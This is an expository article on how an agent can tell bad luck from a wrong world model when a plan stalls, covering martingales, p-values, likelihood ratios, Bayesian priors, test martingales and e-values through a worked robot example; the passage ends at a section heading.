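# Telling bad luck from a wrong model when a plan stops making progress

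## What should expected value do while a plan runs, and what counts as a stall?

When a plan goes badly, the agent carrying it out may have judged the odds correctly and had bad luck, or it may have misjudged them, perhaps because its surroundings changed or contain a danger it never noticed. An unlucky agent can usually carry on, while an agent with a wrong model of the world may be wasting its remaining effort. Research on telling the two apart comes from probability theory, statistics, economics, robotics and the study of how animals and people learn, and these fields have developed it largely separately.

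An *agent* is anything that chooses actions and observes results, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, describes the standard picture, in which the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's *model* is the set of probabilities it assigns to what will happen after each action it might take. A *policy* is a rule that fixes the next action for every possible history of observations, and a *plan* is the policy the agent has adopted, even if it is just a list of steps to do in order. The plan's *expected value* is the probability-weighted average of its total yield, including what the agent has already gained, given the model and everything the agent has observed so far.

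Suppose a robot has 30 attempts, each at reaching a new waypoint worth one unit of value. Its model gives every attempt a 0.8 chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out, so the expected total starts at 30 × 0.8 = 24. A success adds 1 to the value gained and uses up an attempt with an expected value of 0.8, so the total rises by 0.2. A failure adds nothing and uses up the same 0.8, so the total falls by 0.8. If the first ten attempts go S F S F F S F F S F (S for success, F for failure), the total moves through 24.2, 23.4, 23.6, 22.8, 22.0, 22.2, 21.4, 20.6, 20.8 and 20.0. The robot has then reached 4 waypoints where the model predicted 8, and the model still predicts 16 more from the remaining 20 attempts.

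### Why the expected total has no drift

On any one attempt the robot's expected change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The moves up and down cancel on average, and they do so for any plan, including plans whose steps differ in difficulty or depend on one another. To see why, let G(t) be the value gained in the first t steps, T the last step, I(t) everything the agent has observed by step t, and V(t) the value it expects still to come. The expected total is

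M(t) = G(t) + V(t) = E[ G(T) | I(t) ],

where E[ · | I(t) ] means the average under the model, given I(t). The law of iterated expectations holds that if an agent averages the estimates it might hold tomorrow, weighting each by its probability, it gets the estimate it holds today. Applied to M, it gives

E[ M(t+1) | I(t) ] = E[ E[ G(T) | I(t+1) ] | I(t) ] = E[ G(T) | I(t) ] = M(t).

Probabilists call a process with this property a *martingale*. The proof assumes that I(t+1) contains all of I(t), meaning the agent forgets nothing, and that both expectations use the same probabilities and policy.

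Samuelson (2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, a reprint of a 1965 article, derives this result for market prices and extends it to prices that grow by a constant average percentage. An agent that discounts later rewards must allow for a similar known growth rate, which it can remove by converting every reward to its value at the first step. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards, Jia and Zhou (2021), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, base their method for estimating a policy's value on the fact that reward so far plus value to come is a martingale. They work in continuous time, and note that the version for separate steps is equivalent to the Bellman equation, the standard formula that sets the value of a state equal to the expected next reward plus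 the expected value of the next state. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the same idea to split a fixed policy's reward into one surprise per step. Each surprise is the value of the state the agent reached minus the value it expected to reach from the previous state. The robot's shortfall of 4 splits this way into ten surprises, four of +0.2 and six of −0.8.

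People often describe this property by saying that a rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next revision, because if it could, it would have revised already. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models choose experiments, describes it this way and adds that the size of a revision may well be predictable, because the next revision will probably be small when little remains to be observed. "Direction" here refers to the average change. The robot knows that its total will probably rise on the next attempt, since a rise has probability 0.8, but the average change it expects is zero, because a fall is four times as large as a rise.

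The derivation uses only the agent's own probabilities, so even an agent with a badly wrong model expects no drift. The evidence that the model is wrong is in how the total actually changes. If the true chance of success is q, the robot's total changes on average by 0.2q − 0.8(1 − q) = q − 0.8 per attempt. At q = 0.8 that is zero. At q = 0.5 the total falls by an average of 0.3 per attempt, while the robot, still trusting its model, continues to expect no change on average.

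### What replanning does to the estimate

The argument was for a fixed policy. Agents often change their plans when they learn something, and the total can then rise predictably. Suppose we change the example so that the robot passes a side corridor after ten attempts. The corridor is open with probability 0.5, and each attempt inside it succeeds with probability 0.95. Twenty attempts are worth 16 on the main route and 19 in the corridor. If the robot's plan ignores the corridor, the total starts at 24. But anyone who knows that the robot will check the door and take the corridor if it is open should expect the total to rise by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 at that point. If the plan already includes the instruction "take the corridor if it is open", the total starts at 25.5. It then rises by 1.5 if the door is open and falls by 1.5 if it is shut, so the expected change is zero.

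An agent that replans on news it had not planned to use can thus expect a gain, because the best plan chosen after seeing the news is worth at least as much, on average, as the plan chosen before. If the model is correct, sound replanning can raise the expected total on average but cannot lower it, so it cannot explain a persistent fall.

A fall can occur because the agent isn't following the plan that the estimate assumes. In *Martingale approach to control for general jump processes*, Hernández-Hernández, Jacka and Mijatović (2019) study how to minimise costs. They add the cost incurred so far to the lowest expected cost the agent could still achieve. On average, that sum stays constant under the optimal policy and can only stay constant or rise under any other. In terms of value, an agent that assumes it will act optimally and then acts worse will see its total fall on average, even though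 its model is right.

### Three things people call a stall

When an expected total stays level for a long time, the plan may be going exactly as predicted, because the total already includes the progress the agent expected to make. If the robot's attempts went S S S S F over and over, its total would return to 24 after every fifth attempt, while the number of waypoints reached would rise by four each time. The value still to come shrinks from 24 to 0 over the 30 attempts however well they go, so a decline in it isn't a sign of trouble either.

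A total that keeps falling is the more serious case. A *stall* here means a stretch of execution in which results fall persistently short of what the model predicted, as they did in the robot's first ten attempts. Even so, a steady fall does not by itself prove the model wrong. Suppose a prospector has 50 sites to drill, each with a 1% chance of a find worth 1,000. The plan's expected value starts at 500 and drops by 10 with every dry hole. If the model is exactly right, there is still about a 60% chance (0.99 to the power 50) that all 50 holes are dry and the estimate falls to zero without ever rising. More generally, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that for any path an expected value might trace, some process makes that path as probable as one likes. How suspicious a fall is depends on how improbable the model makes it,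 which in turn depends on the scale of gains and losses the model allows. Statisticians can measure this with tools such as the test martingale, which is the running wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the model.

In the third situation, which is the easiest to miss, progress stops but the estimate stays level because it doesn't properly account for the failures. Suppose the robot's display still read 24 after the ten attempts above. With 4 waypoints reached, the robot would have to succeed on all 20 remaining attempts to reach 24, whereas the model gives each attempt a 0.8 chance of success. One more failure would make 24 impossible. The estimate can stay at 24 only if someone raises the forecast for the remaining attempts by exactly the shortfall so far, or if nobody has entered the failures.

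Augenblick and Rabin give a general way to measure this fault. They show that the expected sum of squared changes in an agent's expected value equals the expected fall in its variance, the usual measure of how uncertain the value is. In their simplest case, the probability that two fair coins both land heads starts at 1/4, moves to 1/2 or 0 after the first toss, and ends at 1 or 0. The sum of the squared changes averages 3/16 over the four possible outcomes, which equals the starting variance. For the robot, each outstanding attempt contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance, so the variance drops from 4.8 to 3.2 over ten attempts, and the squared changes should total about 1.6. They total 4.0 for the actual sequence and 0 for a display stuck at 24.

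A test for drift alone would not catch the stuck display. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes such a test for language models, which regresses each change in belief on the belief before it. A frozen estimate passes because every change is zero, so the slope is zero too. The comparison with variance can also miss a frozen estimate because, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, someone who overlooks a signal and leaves it out of their stated uncertainty behaves just like a rational person who never received it. To catch a frozen estimate, one needs a record of the events themselves or has to wait until the plan ends. If the robot keeps reaching four of every ten waypoints, a display frozen at 24 must drop to 12 at the finish.

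The robot learns from visible failures, but an agent can also learn from nothing happening. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) describes an agent working towards a single improvement that may come at any step from 1 to T, or never. After each step without the improvement, the agent rules out that step and divides the probability of each remaining possibility by one minus the probability it had given that step. Suppose it began with 0.08 on each of ten steps and 0.2 on "never". The probability of "never" rises to 0.33 after five barren steps, to 0.71 after nine and to 1 after ten. An agent that still gives the project its original 80% chance at step nine has failed to update. The probability of success can also rise when nothing happens. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who wins an election only by avoiding any gaffe until polling day. With three days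 left and an even chance of a gaffe on each, the probability of winning is 1/8, and it doubles with every day that passes without one.

While a plan is making no progress, its expected value should stay constant only if, under the model, the unproductive steps don't affect the total. For example, someone rolling a die until a six comes up, with unlimited free rolls and no hurry, loses nothing by rolling a two. If there is a deadline or each roll costs money, every miss must lower the estimate.

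### What can lie behind a stall

Seven causes could produce a record like the robot's. The table gives an example of each and its effect on the expected total that the robot computes from its own records and model.

| Cause | What is true | Average change in the total per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Every attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 | 0 |
| Opponent | Someone picks which attempts fail | Whatever the opponent likes, between −0.8 and +0.2 |
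| Model wrong from the start | The chance was 0.4 all along | −0.4 from the first attempt |
| Change point | The chance was 0.8, then dropped to 0.4 | 0 before the drop, −0.4 after it |
| Hazard | Loose gravel, absent from the model, halves the chance on some stretches | −0.4 on gravel, 0 elsewhere |
| Faulty sensor | The robot reaches 0.8 of its waypoints, but half the arrivals go unrecorded | −0.4 on record, 0 in fact |
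| Miscomputed value estimate | Attempts succeed with probability 0.8, but the planner started the total at 27 | −0.1, as the error of 3 works itself out over 30 attempts |

*Bad luck* means unfavourable outcomes drawn from the model's probabilities. It doesn't change the odds of later outcomes. If luck explains the robot's ten attempts, its best forecast for the final count is 20. Expecting good luck to bring the total back towards 24 would contradict the model.

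The phrase "adversarial randomness" can refer to either of the first two rows. Used loosely, it means bad luck. In the strict sense, an opponent picks the outcomes that the model assumes are random, and computer scientists distinguish opponents by what they know when they choose. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026), which concerns programs that mix coin flips with hostile choices, uses a 1990 definition in which an *oblivious* adversary knows the algorithm but must write down all its choices before the first move. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) similarly gives the oblivious adversary complete knowledge of the agent's algorithm but no control over its randomness. Such an opponent can't react to a coin flip, so it doesn't matter whether its choice comes before or after the flip. An opponent who can react is more dangerous. If the task is to name the side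 on which a coin did *not* land, an opponent who sees the coin first always succeeds, and one who must commit beforehand succeeds half the time. An oblivious opponent of the robot would block a fixed list of waypoints overnight, while one who watches could block whichever waypoint the robot approaches next. The figure 0.8 doesn't describe how the outcomes arise in either case, so the no-drift result can't be relied on.

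The next three rows overlap. A *change point* is the moment when the environment starts to follow different probabilities, making the model wrong. A *hazard* is a feature of the environment that lowers the plan's chance of success and is missing from the model. Gravel that was there from the beginning makes the model wrong from the start, whereas a truck spilling gravel at noon creates a change point. The pattern of failures helps to separate these cases, since a hazard tied to a place produces failures that cluster there and a change point produces failures that cluster late. The robot failed three of its first five attempts and three of its last five, which gives no hint of a change partway through, though ten attempts can hardly settle the question.

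A model can also be wrong because the true process is not among the hypotheses the agent considers, which is called *misspecification*. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as normal for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about, because the agent is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Such an agent can update its beliefs by the correct rule and still become confident in a false hypothesis.

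A faulty sensor can make the record wrong even when the world behaves as modelled. If a sensor misses half the robot's arrivals, it logs a success with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the robot can't distinguish this from a true success rate of 0.4 using the sequence of S and F alone. It needs a second source, such as a camera at the waypoints. When errors are as often high as low, a reading that is too high tends to be followed by a lower one. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that independent errors of variance σ² in the reported belief add 2σ² per step to the expected movement. This extra movement can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts, and Akke and colleagues had to correct for it. Such errors make the line jagged, but a faulty sensor produces a steady decline only if it errs mostly in one direction.

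That leaves mistakes in the calculation. A plan's expected value can be hard to compute even when every probability in the model is right, so planners approximate it. The estimate may then change because the planner has computed more, even though nothing has happened in the world. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example in a summary of its paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. The task is to guess the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the sensible guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the guess to 90.5, and the digit for 102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. ARC's principle is that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but ARC has not found a satisfactory way to make this exact.

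Planners break that principle easily. A planner that compares many plans using rough estimates and picks the highest will tend to pick one it has overestimated, and the plan's expected value will then fall as its true value becomes clear. But in that case, individual outcomes still occur at the rate the model predicts. The robot's model predicted eight successes in ten, and the robot recorded four. A mistake in adding up the plan's value can't produce that gap.

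## When is a run of bad outcomes too improbable to be luck?

Under the robot's model, its record of exactly four successes in ten attempts had a probability of 210 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶ = 0.55%, where 210 is the number of possible orders of four successes and six failures. Three or fewer successes add another 0.09%, so the chance of doing this badly or worse by luck alone is 0.64%, or about 1 in 157. This figure is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis being tested is true.

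### From improbable to false

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who popularised p-values in the 1920s, reasoned that a very small p-value leaves two possibilities: either something exceptionally rare has happened, or the theory is false. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes the remark from a book Fisher published in 1956, and philosophers call it *Fisher's disjunction*. In a far more extreme example from the same work, boys outnumber girls in each of 82 years. If boys and girls are equally likely, the probability of this is 2⁻⁸², or about 1 in 5 million billion billion, and nobody would attribute it to luck. The robot's 0.64% is harder to judge, and the disjunction alone isn't enough to decide which possibility to believe.

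Concluding that a model is false because it made an outcome improbable requires a further principle. The usual candidate is *Cournot's principle*, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot, which holds that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the idea to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and distinguish a strong form from a weak one. Under the strong form, the event will not happen on the one trial in question. If it does, the model must be wrong, and the agent can reject it without further argument. Under the weak form, such events are only rare over many trials. An agent that accepts just the weak form knows it will seldom reject a correct model, but it may be doing so this time.

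German critics objected that an event can happen however small its probability, and Emanuel Czuber's 1903 textbook dismissed the principle for that reason. Shafer and Vovk think the dispute may be partly a quibble about words, because both sides act as if very improbable events will not happen. *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024) goes further than the German critics. It calls the belief that improbable events normally don't happen a metaphysical assumption, which many statisticians reject, and adds that "unlikely to be true" does not mean "false". *Random Variables aren't Random* (2025) responds by adding an explicit premise that the observed result is not exceptionally rare. The robot's record then contradicts the combination of the model and this premise, so at least one of them is false. This deduction is valid, but the agent still has to decide which one to give up.

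The robot also has to decide how rare is too rare. Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix the limit and suggested 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Shafer and Vovk report that the French mathematician Émile Borel considered a probability negligible on the human scale only at one in a million. Fisher at first recommended 1 in 20 as a convenient convention, but *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026) quotes his later view that no scientist uses the same level in all circumstances. At 0.64%, the robot's record would count against its model by Fisher's early convention and Bernoulli's limit of 1 in 100, but not by Bernoulli's limit of 1 in 1,000 or by Borel's. A sensible limit depends on how much harm would come from a false alarm and from carrying on with a wrong model.

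### Why the agent must fix the test in advance

Any detailed record of a long plan is improbable, even when the model is right. The robot's exact sequence, S F S F F S F F S F, has probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶, or about 0.003%. But if the robot had succeeded eight times in ten, just as predicted, the exact order of its successes and failures would still have had a probability of only 0.67%, almost the same as the 0.64% that seemed suspicious. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) points out that a literal use of Cournot's principle could rule out every possible history, and with it any reality at all.

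The remedy is to decide which results would be suspicious before seeing any. "Four or fewer successes in the first ten attempts" is a fair test if the robot's designers chose it before the robot set out. The test would be unfair if someone looked through 30 attempts, picked the worst ten in a row and calculated their probability as if there had been no others. Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the robot monitors 100 independent quantities, such as wheel slip and battery drain, and raises an alarm if any of them does something with a probability of 0.64%. Even if its model is right about all of them, there is a 47% chance of at least one alarm.

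An outcome can look suspicious even if nobody specified it beforehand. In *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, Gurevich and Passmore (2011) imagine 41 tosses of a fair coin. A jumble of heads and tails is no surprise, but heads on every toss except the last would suggest cheating, although each exact sequence has probability 2⁻⁴¹. They explain that the second sequence has a short description, which someone could easily have written down before the tosses, so the description is effectively independent of the result. Their real example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey, whose draws for ballot position gave Democrats the top line 40 times out of 41. If both parties had an even chance in each draw, a result at least that favourable to Democrats would occur about once in 50 billion such series. The state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure in 1985 but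 did not order them, and Caputo went unpunished.

Gurevich and Passmore admit that this approach leaves an "annoying freedom" to choose the threshold, the language of description and the background facts that count as relevant. They expect experience and agreed standards to reduce this freedom, but don't think theory can remove it. An agent that chooses its test before it starts avoids most of the problem.

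### Compared with what?

The psychologist Jacob Cohen attacked Fisher's reasoning with a parody. If a person is American, they are probably not a member of Congress. This person is a member of Congress, so they are probably not American. The conclusion is absurd, and Cohen took this to show that a small p-value can't count against a hypothesis. *To P or not to P* (2013) defends Fisher with a reply by Hagen, who noted that Fisher's hypothesis is about a population, while Cohen's is about the individual in the sample. The correct parallel would be that either something rare has happened or this person is not a random draw from the American population, which is a reasonable conclusion.

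Still, Hagen's reply does not refute one point in Cohen's example. Membership of Congress is rare among Americans but impossible for anyone else, so it is strong evidence that the person *is* American. Advocates of *likelihoodism* make this kind of comparison their general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism as the view that statisticians should ask only whether the evidence supports one hypothesis over another. Richard Royall, one of its leading proponents, held that observations are never evidence about a single hypothesis on its own.

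Likelihoodists measure support by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observations under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Take the hazard to be loose gravel that cuts the robot's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4 on every attempt. Each success is then half as probable under the hazard as under the model (0.4/0.8), and each failure is three times as probable (0.6/0.2). For four successes and six failures,

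(1/2)⁴ × 3⁶ = 729/16 ≈ 45.6.

The record is 45.6 times as probable if the gravel is there. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) gives the customary benchmarks, by which a ratio above 8 is fairly strong evidence and one above 32 is strong.

The conclusion can reverse depending on which alternative the model is compared with. Suppose the only alternative to the robot's model were that the ground is unusually firm and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95. The record would then be about 2,060 times as probable under the original model as under the alternative, so the robot should keep its model even with a p-value of 0.64%.

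The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks this approach gives up too much. In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), she objects that learning one hypothesis is less likely than another doesn't give her evidence for or against either. The firm-ground example also supports her. A robot that considered only 0.8 and 0.95 would record 2,060-to-1 evidence for 0.8 from ten attempts that fit 0.8 badly. Likelihood ratios rank the hypotheses an agent has thought of, but an agent that has overlooked the gravel needs some sign that none of them fits. A p-value can provide that sign without specifying a rival hypothesis, as can other checks of a model's predictions against the results.

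### How the hazard can have a probability of only 32%

Bayesians accept the likelihood ratio but say that an agent should also consider how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* gives the example of a tuberculosis test that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. A positive result is 99 times as probable in someone with tuberculosis as in someone without it. But if, say, one person in 10,000 has the disease and doctors test someone at random, a positive result raises the probability of tuberculosis to only about 1%.

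Suppose one route in 100 has had gravel in the past, so the prior odds of gravel are 1 to 99. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of 45.6 gives posterior odds of 45.6 to 99, or a probability of 45.6/(45.6 + 99) = 32%. The robot's record is very improbable under its model, but if gravel is the only alternative, the model is still about twice as likely to be right as wrong.

The table shows how both figures can be correct. It covers 100,000 hypothetical runs of ten attempts each, 1,000 of them on gravel, and gives the expected number of runs with each result.

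| Successes in ten attempts | Runs without gravel (99,000) | Runs on gravel (1,000) | Share of these runs on gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 | 545 | 251 | 32% |
| 3 or fewer | 86 | 382 | 82% |
| 4 or fewer | 631 | 633 | 50% |

Of the 99,000 runs without gravel, 631 end with four or fewer successes, which gives the p-value of 0.64%. The 32% is the share of runs with exactly four successes that are on gravel, 251 out of 796. If the robot mistook the p-value for the probability that its model is right, it would assign gravel a probability above 99% instead of 32%.

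The last row of the table shows another difference. An agent told only that the robot had "four or fewer" successes should put the probability of gravel at 50%, because this includes runs with fewer than four successes, in which gravel is much more likely. The robot knows it had exactly four. *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014) notes that a p-value always includes more extreme results that did not occur, which critics of p-values have long complained about. Here the extra results make little difference to the p-value itself, which would be 0.55% without them.

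The Bayesian answer depends heavily on the prior, which can be hard to justify. If gravel lies on one route in ten, the same record implies an 84% probability of gravel on this route, but if it lies on one route in 1,000, the probability is only 4%. A robot with good records of earlier routes can base its prior on them, but one entering unfamiliar country has little basis for choosing one. The likelihood ratio of 45.6 may also overstate the evidence, because it compares the original model with a success rate of 0.4, the rate the robot observed. No other fixed rate would give a higher ratio. If the robot chose 0.4 only after seeing its results, the ratio is inflated in the same way as a p-value from a test chosen after seeing the data.

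### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

So far the robot has done one test, after ten attempts. A real agent will want to check its model after every step, because waiting could waste the rest of the plan. Ordinary significance tests do not allow testing after every step.

Suppose the robot calculates a new p-value after each attempt and raises an alarm as soon as one is 5% or below. If its first two attempts fail, the p-value is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and it raises an alarm immediately. Otherwise, three failures in the first four attempts would raise one, and later attempts add more chances. If the model is correct, the probability of at least one false alarm is 8% by the tenth attempt and about 14% by the thirtieth. A single test after the thirtieth attempt, also at the 5% level, would raise a false alarm only 2.6% of the time. Repeated testing raises more false alarms because one bad run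 at any point is enough, and later successes can't cancel the alarm. If the robot kept testing indefinitely, it would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that checking results repeatedly and stopping once they are significant can produce false positives. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that Anscombe called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. They also cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. Planned checks of this kind don't affect Bayesian agents whose priors express what they actually believed beforehand, but they can cause problems for the many analyses that use priors chosen for convenience. Ramdas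 and colleagues would rather give researchers a method that lets them check at any time than keep telling them not to check.

### The gambler who bets against the model

Their method is based on the idea that if a model's probabilities are right, nobody can reliably make money by betting at the odds they imply. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and follows the robot. Before each attempt, he can buy success tickets for 0.8 each, which pay 1 unit if the attempt succeeds, and failure tickets for 0.2 each, which pay 1 unit if it fails. These prices are fair under the model. The gambler suspects gravel, so each time he spends 40% of his money on success tickets and 60% on failure tickets. After a success he has 0.4/0.8 = 1/2 of what he had before, and after a failure he has 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as much.

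Over the robot's ten attempts, the bettor's wealth goes from 1 to 0.5, 1.5, 0.75, 2.25, 6.75, 3.4, 10.1, 30.4, 15.2 and finally 45.6. His wealth is again the likelihood ratio, because each bet multiplies it by the probability of the outcome under the gravel hypothesis divided by its probability under the model. If the gravel hypothesis is right, no other way of betting makes his money grow faster in the long run.

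If the model is right, the gambler expects no gain, because his wealth after the next attempt will average 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 times his present wealth. His wealth is therefore a martingale, like the robot's expected total. A martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero is a *test martingale*. The method also works when a plan's steps differ in difficulty, because the gambler can use whatever probabilities the model gives for the next step. It still works if the model gives only a minimum chance of success, such as 0.8. If the true chance were 0.9, his wealth would shrink on average to 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 of its previous size with each attempt, so he could grow rich only by luck.

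The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 how unlikely the gambler is to get rich if the model is right. For any threshold b greater than 1, *Ville's inequality* states that

P(wealth ever reaches b) ≤ 1/b.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as his wealth reaches b, or after N attempts if that comes first. His bets are fair, so his average final wealth under the model's probabilities is still 1. He ends with at least b in the runs where he reaches b, and at least zero in the others. The average is therefore at least b times the probability of reaching b, and since the average is 1, that probability is at most 1/b. This holds for every N, so it also holds if he can bet forever.

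Suppose that before it starts, the robot decides to reject its model if the gambler's wealth ever reaches 100. If the model is correct, the robot has at most a 1% chance of rejecting it, no matter how often it checks the wealth or when it stops. After ten attempts the wealth is 45.6, so the robot doesn't reject the model yet. It would do so after another failure, which would raise the wealth to 137, whereas a success would lower the wealth to 22.8.

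A single test after ten attempts would have rejected the model at the 1% level, because 0.64% is less than 1%. The gambler's test gives a weaker result from the same record because it guards against false alarms at every check, not just one. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn the gambler's wealth into a p-value that stays valid however often the agent checks, by dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far. For the robot, that is 1/45.6, or 2.2%.

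Ville's limit is often higher than the real chance of a false alarm. With a correct model, the robot's gambler would reach 100 within the 30 attempts only about 0.6% of the time. De la Peña and colleagues account for the gap exactly by splitting a test martingale's average final wealth, which is 1, into three parts: the threshold b times the probability of reaching it, the average amount by which the wealth overshoots it, and the average contribution from runs that never reach it. For the robot these are about 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05. The overshoot is large because each failure triples the gambler's money, which often takes it well past 100.

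An agent that knows when its plan will end can use a lower threshold. In one of de la Peña and colleagues' examples, the model is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, Ville's inequality requires a threshold of 20, and the test then detects the biased coin within 150 tosses 64% of the time. An exact calculation for 150 tosses allows a threshold of 13.2, which raises the detection rate to 71%, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds if the tosses continue past 150.

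### When the agent doesn't know what hazard to expect

The gambler's wealth at any moment when he might stop is an example of an *e-value*. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define this as a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Large e-values count against the hypothesis, as small p-values do. If a second robot follows the first, and its gambler starts with fresh money and chooses his bets before seeing the results, the agent can multiply the two e-values. For example, 45.6 and 3 give about 137, the same as if one gambler had carried his winnings over. This works even if the agent sends the second robot only because the first result looked worrying.

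The agent rarely knows how bad a hazard might be, so the gambler can divide his money among several hypotheses. This is called the *method of mixtures*. Suppose he puts a third of his money on each of three success rates, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and never moves money between them. A full unit staked on each would have grown to 20.25, 45.6 and 16 after the ten attempts, so his total wealth is their average, 27.3. An average of fair bets is also a fair bet, so if the model is correct, his wealth is still a martingale and Ville's inequality applies as before.

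If 0.4 turns out to be the right rate, the mixture leaves him with 27.3, while the gambler who bet everything on 0.4 has 45.6. He also needs two more failures to pass 100 instead of one. But he always has at least a third of what he would have made by betting everything on the best of his three hypotheses. And because he fixed the shares before the first attempt, he can't be choosing the alternative after the fact. Ramdas and colleagues point out that these shares need not express anyone's beliefs. A poor choice of shares slows down the test but doesn't make false alarms more likely, whereas a poor Bayesian prior changes the conclusion.

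### What a failure to reject leaves open

The model can be wrong even if the gambler hasn't reached 100. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* notes that a p-value above the threshold gives no information about the size of the true effect, and the gambler's test has the same limitation. Suppose there is gravel everywhere and the robot's true success rate is 0.4 from the start. The chance that the gambler's wealth has never reached 100 is still 57% after ten attempts and 5% after all 30. How long an agent should expect to wait before the test detects a wrong model depends mainly on how far the hazard shifts the probabilities.

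A gambler who bets against a false model may still lose money by betting on the wrong alternative. Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.8 but the true rate is 0.65, so that 100 attempts typically include about 65 successes. With 65 successes, a gambler who started with 1 unit and bet everything on a rate of 0.4 would have about 0.001 units left, which looks like strong support for the model. A gambler who bet everything on 0.6 would have about 260. Falling wealth therefore shows only that the gambler's alternative predicted worse than the model, not that the model is true.

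A test can also miss an error because the agent never does anything that would expose it. An experiment in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) shows this when the uncertain part of the world is another agent. The paper's method, which dates from the mid-2010s, lets one agent test its model of how another chooses actions, with no need to specify a rival model. At each step, the model gives a probability for every action the other agent might take. The method scores how well the other agent's actual actions fit these probabilities, and compares this score with that of an artificial sequence of actions drawn from the model. It then draws more artificial sequences, usually 50, to estimate how much the two scores would differ by chance if the model were right. It rejects the model when the observed difference is too extreme, using a threshold of 0.01.

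They combined up to three ways of scoring. The first compares the model's probability for the action the other agent chose with its probability for the most likely action. The second compares the chosen action's probability with the probabilities of actions drawn at random from the model. The third compares how often the other agent took each action overall with how often the model predicted it would.

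In the main experiment, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each. The other agent acted at random, with probabilities that changed from step to step, and the model of it was correct in half of the interactions. With most combinations of scores, the method judged correctly whether the model was wrong at nearly 100% of the steps, whether the agents had 2, 10 or 20 actions to choose from. The main exception was the score based on overall frequencies, which almost always failed to detect a wrong model when used alone, because all these random behaviours use each action about equally often over a long interaction. An agent that checks only its overall success rate could miss a fault in the same way if its model is too optimistic in some places and too pessimistic in others, and the errors cancel out.

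These accuracy figures are averages over time steps. They don't show how often the method rejected a correct model at least once during the 10,000 steps, which is what matters to an agent that abandons its plan at the first alarm. The method tests repeatedly and has no guarantee like Ville's to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Its p-value is also an approximation. The method divides the height of the fitted probability curve at the observed result by the height at its peak, instead of adding up the probability of all results at least as extreme. For a bell-shaped curve, that ratio falls below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the centre, which happens by chance only about 0.24% of the time. Each test is therefore stricter than its nominal 1% level, which reduces false alarms but doesn't put a limit on them.

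The method did less well when the other agent responded to what the first one did. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran ten interactions in each of 78 simple two-player games, with behaviours that included decision trees and neural networks. Correct models generally passed, but results for wrong models were mixed, and no choice of scores helped. A decision tree picks its next action based on what its opponent did earlier, so an opponent who always behaves in similar ways reaches only a few of its branches. If the model is wrong only about the other branches, the record cannot reveal the mistake. When the first agent acted at random and so explored more of the tree, the method detected many more wrong models of decision trees. It still missed many wrong models of neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities. Similarly, gravel on a path the robot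 never takes cannot cause a failure, so the gambler cannot win by betting on it.

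## How long does it take to detect a hazard?

Even when the robot does drive over gravel, the gambler who bets against its model needs time to win enough money to count as strong evidence that the model is wrong. The time needed depends on how much evidence an average attempt provides, which the robot's designers can calculate before it sets out.

### The information number

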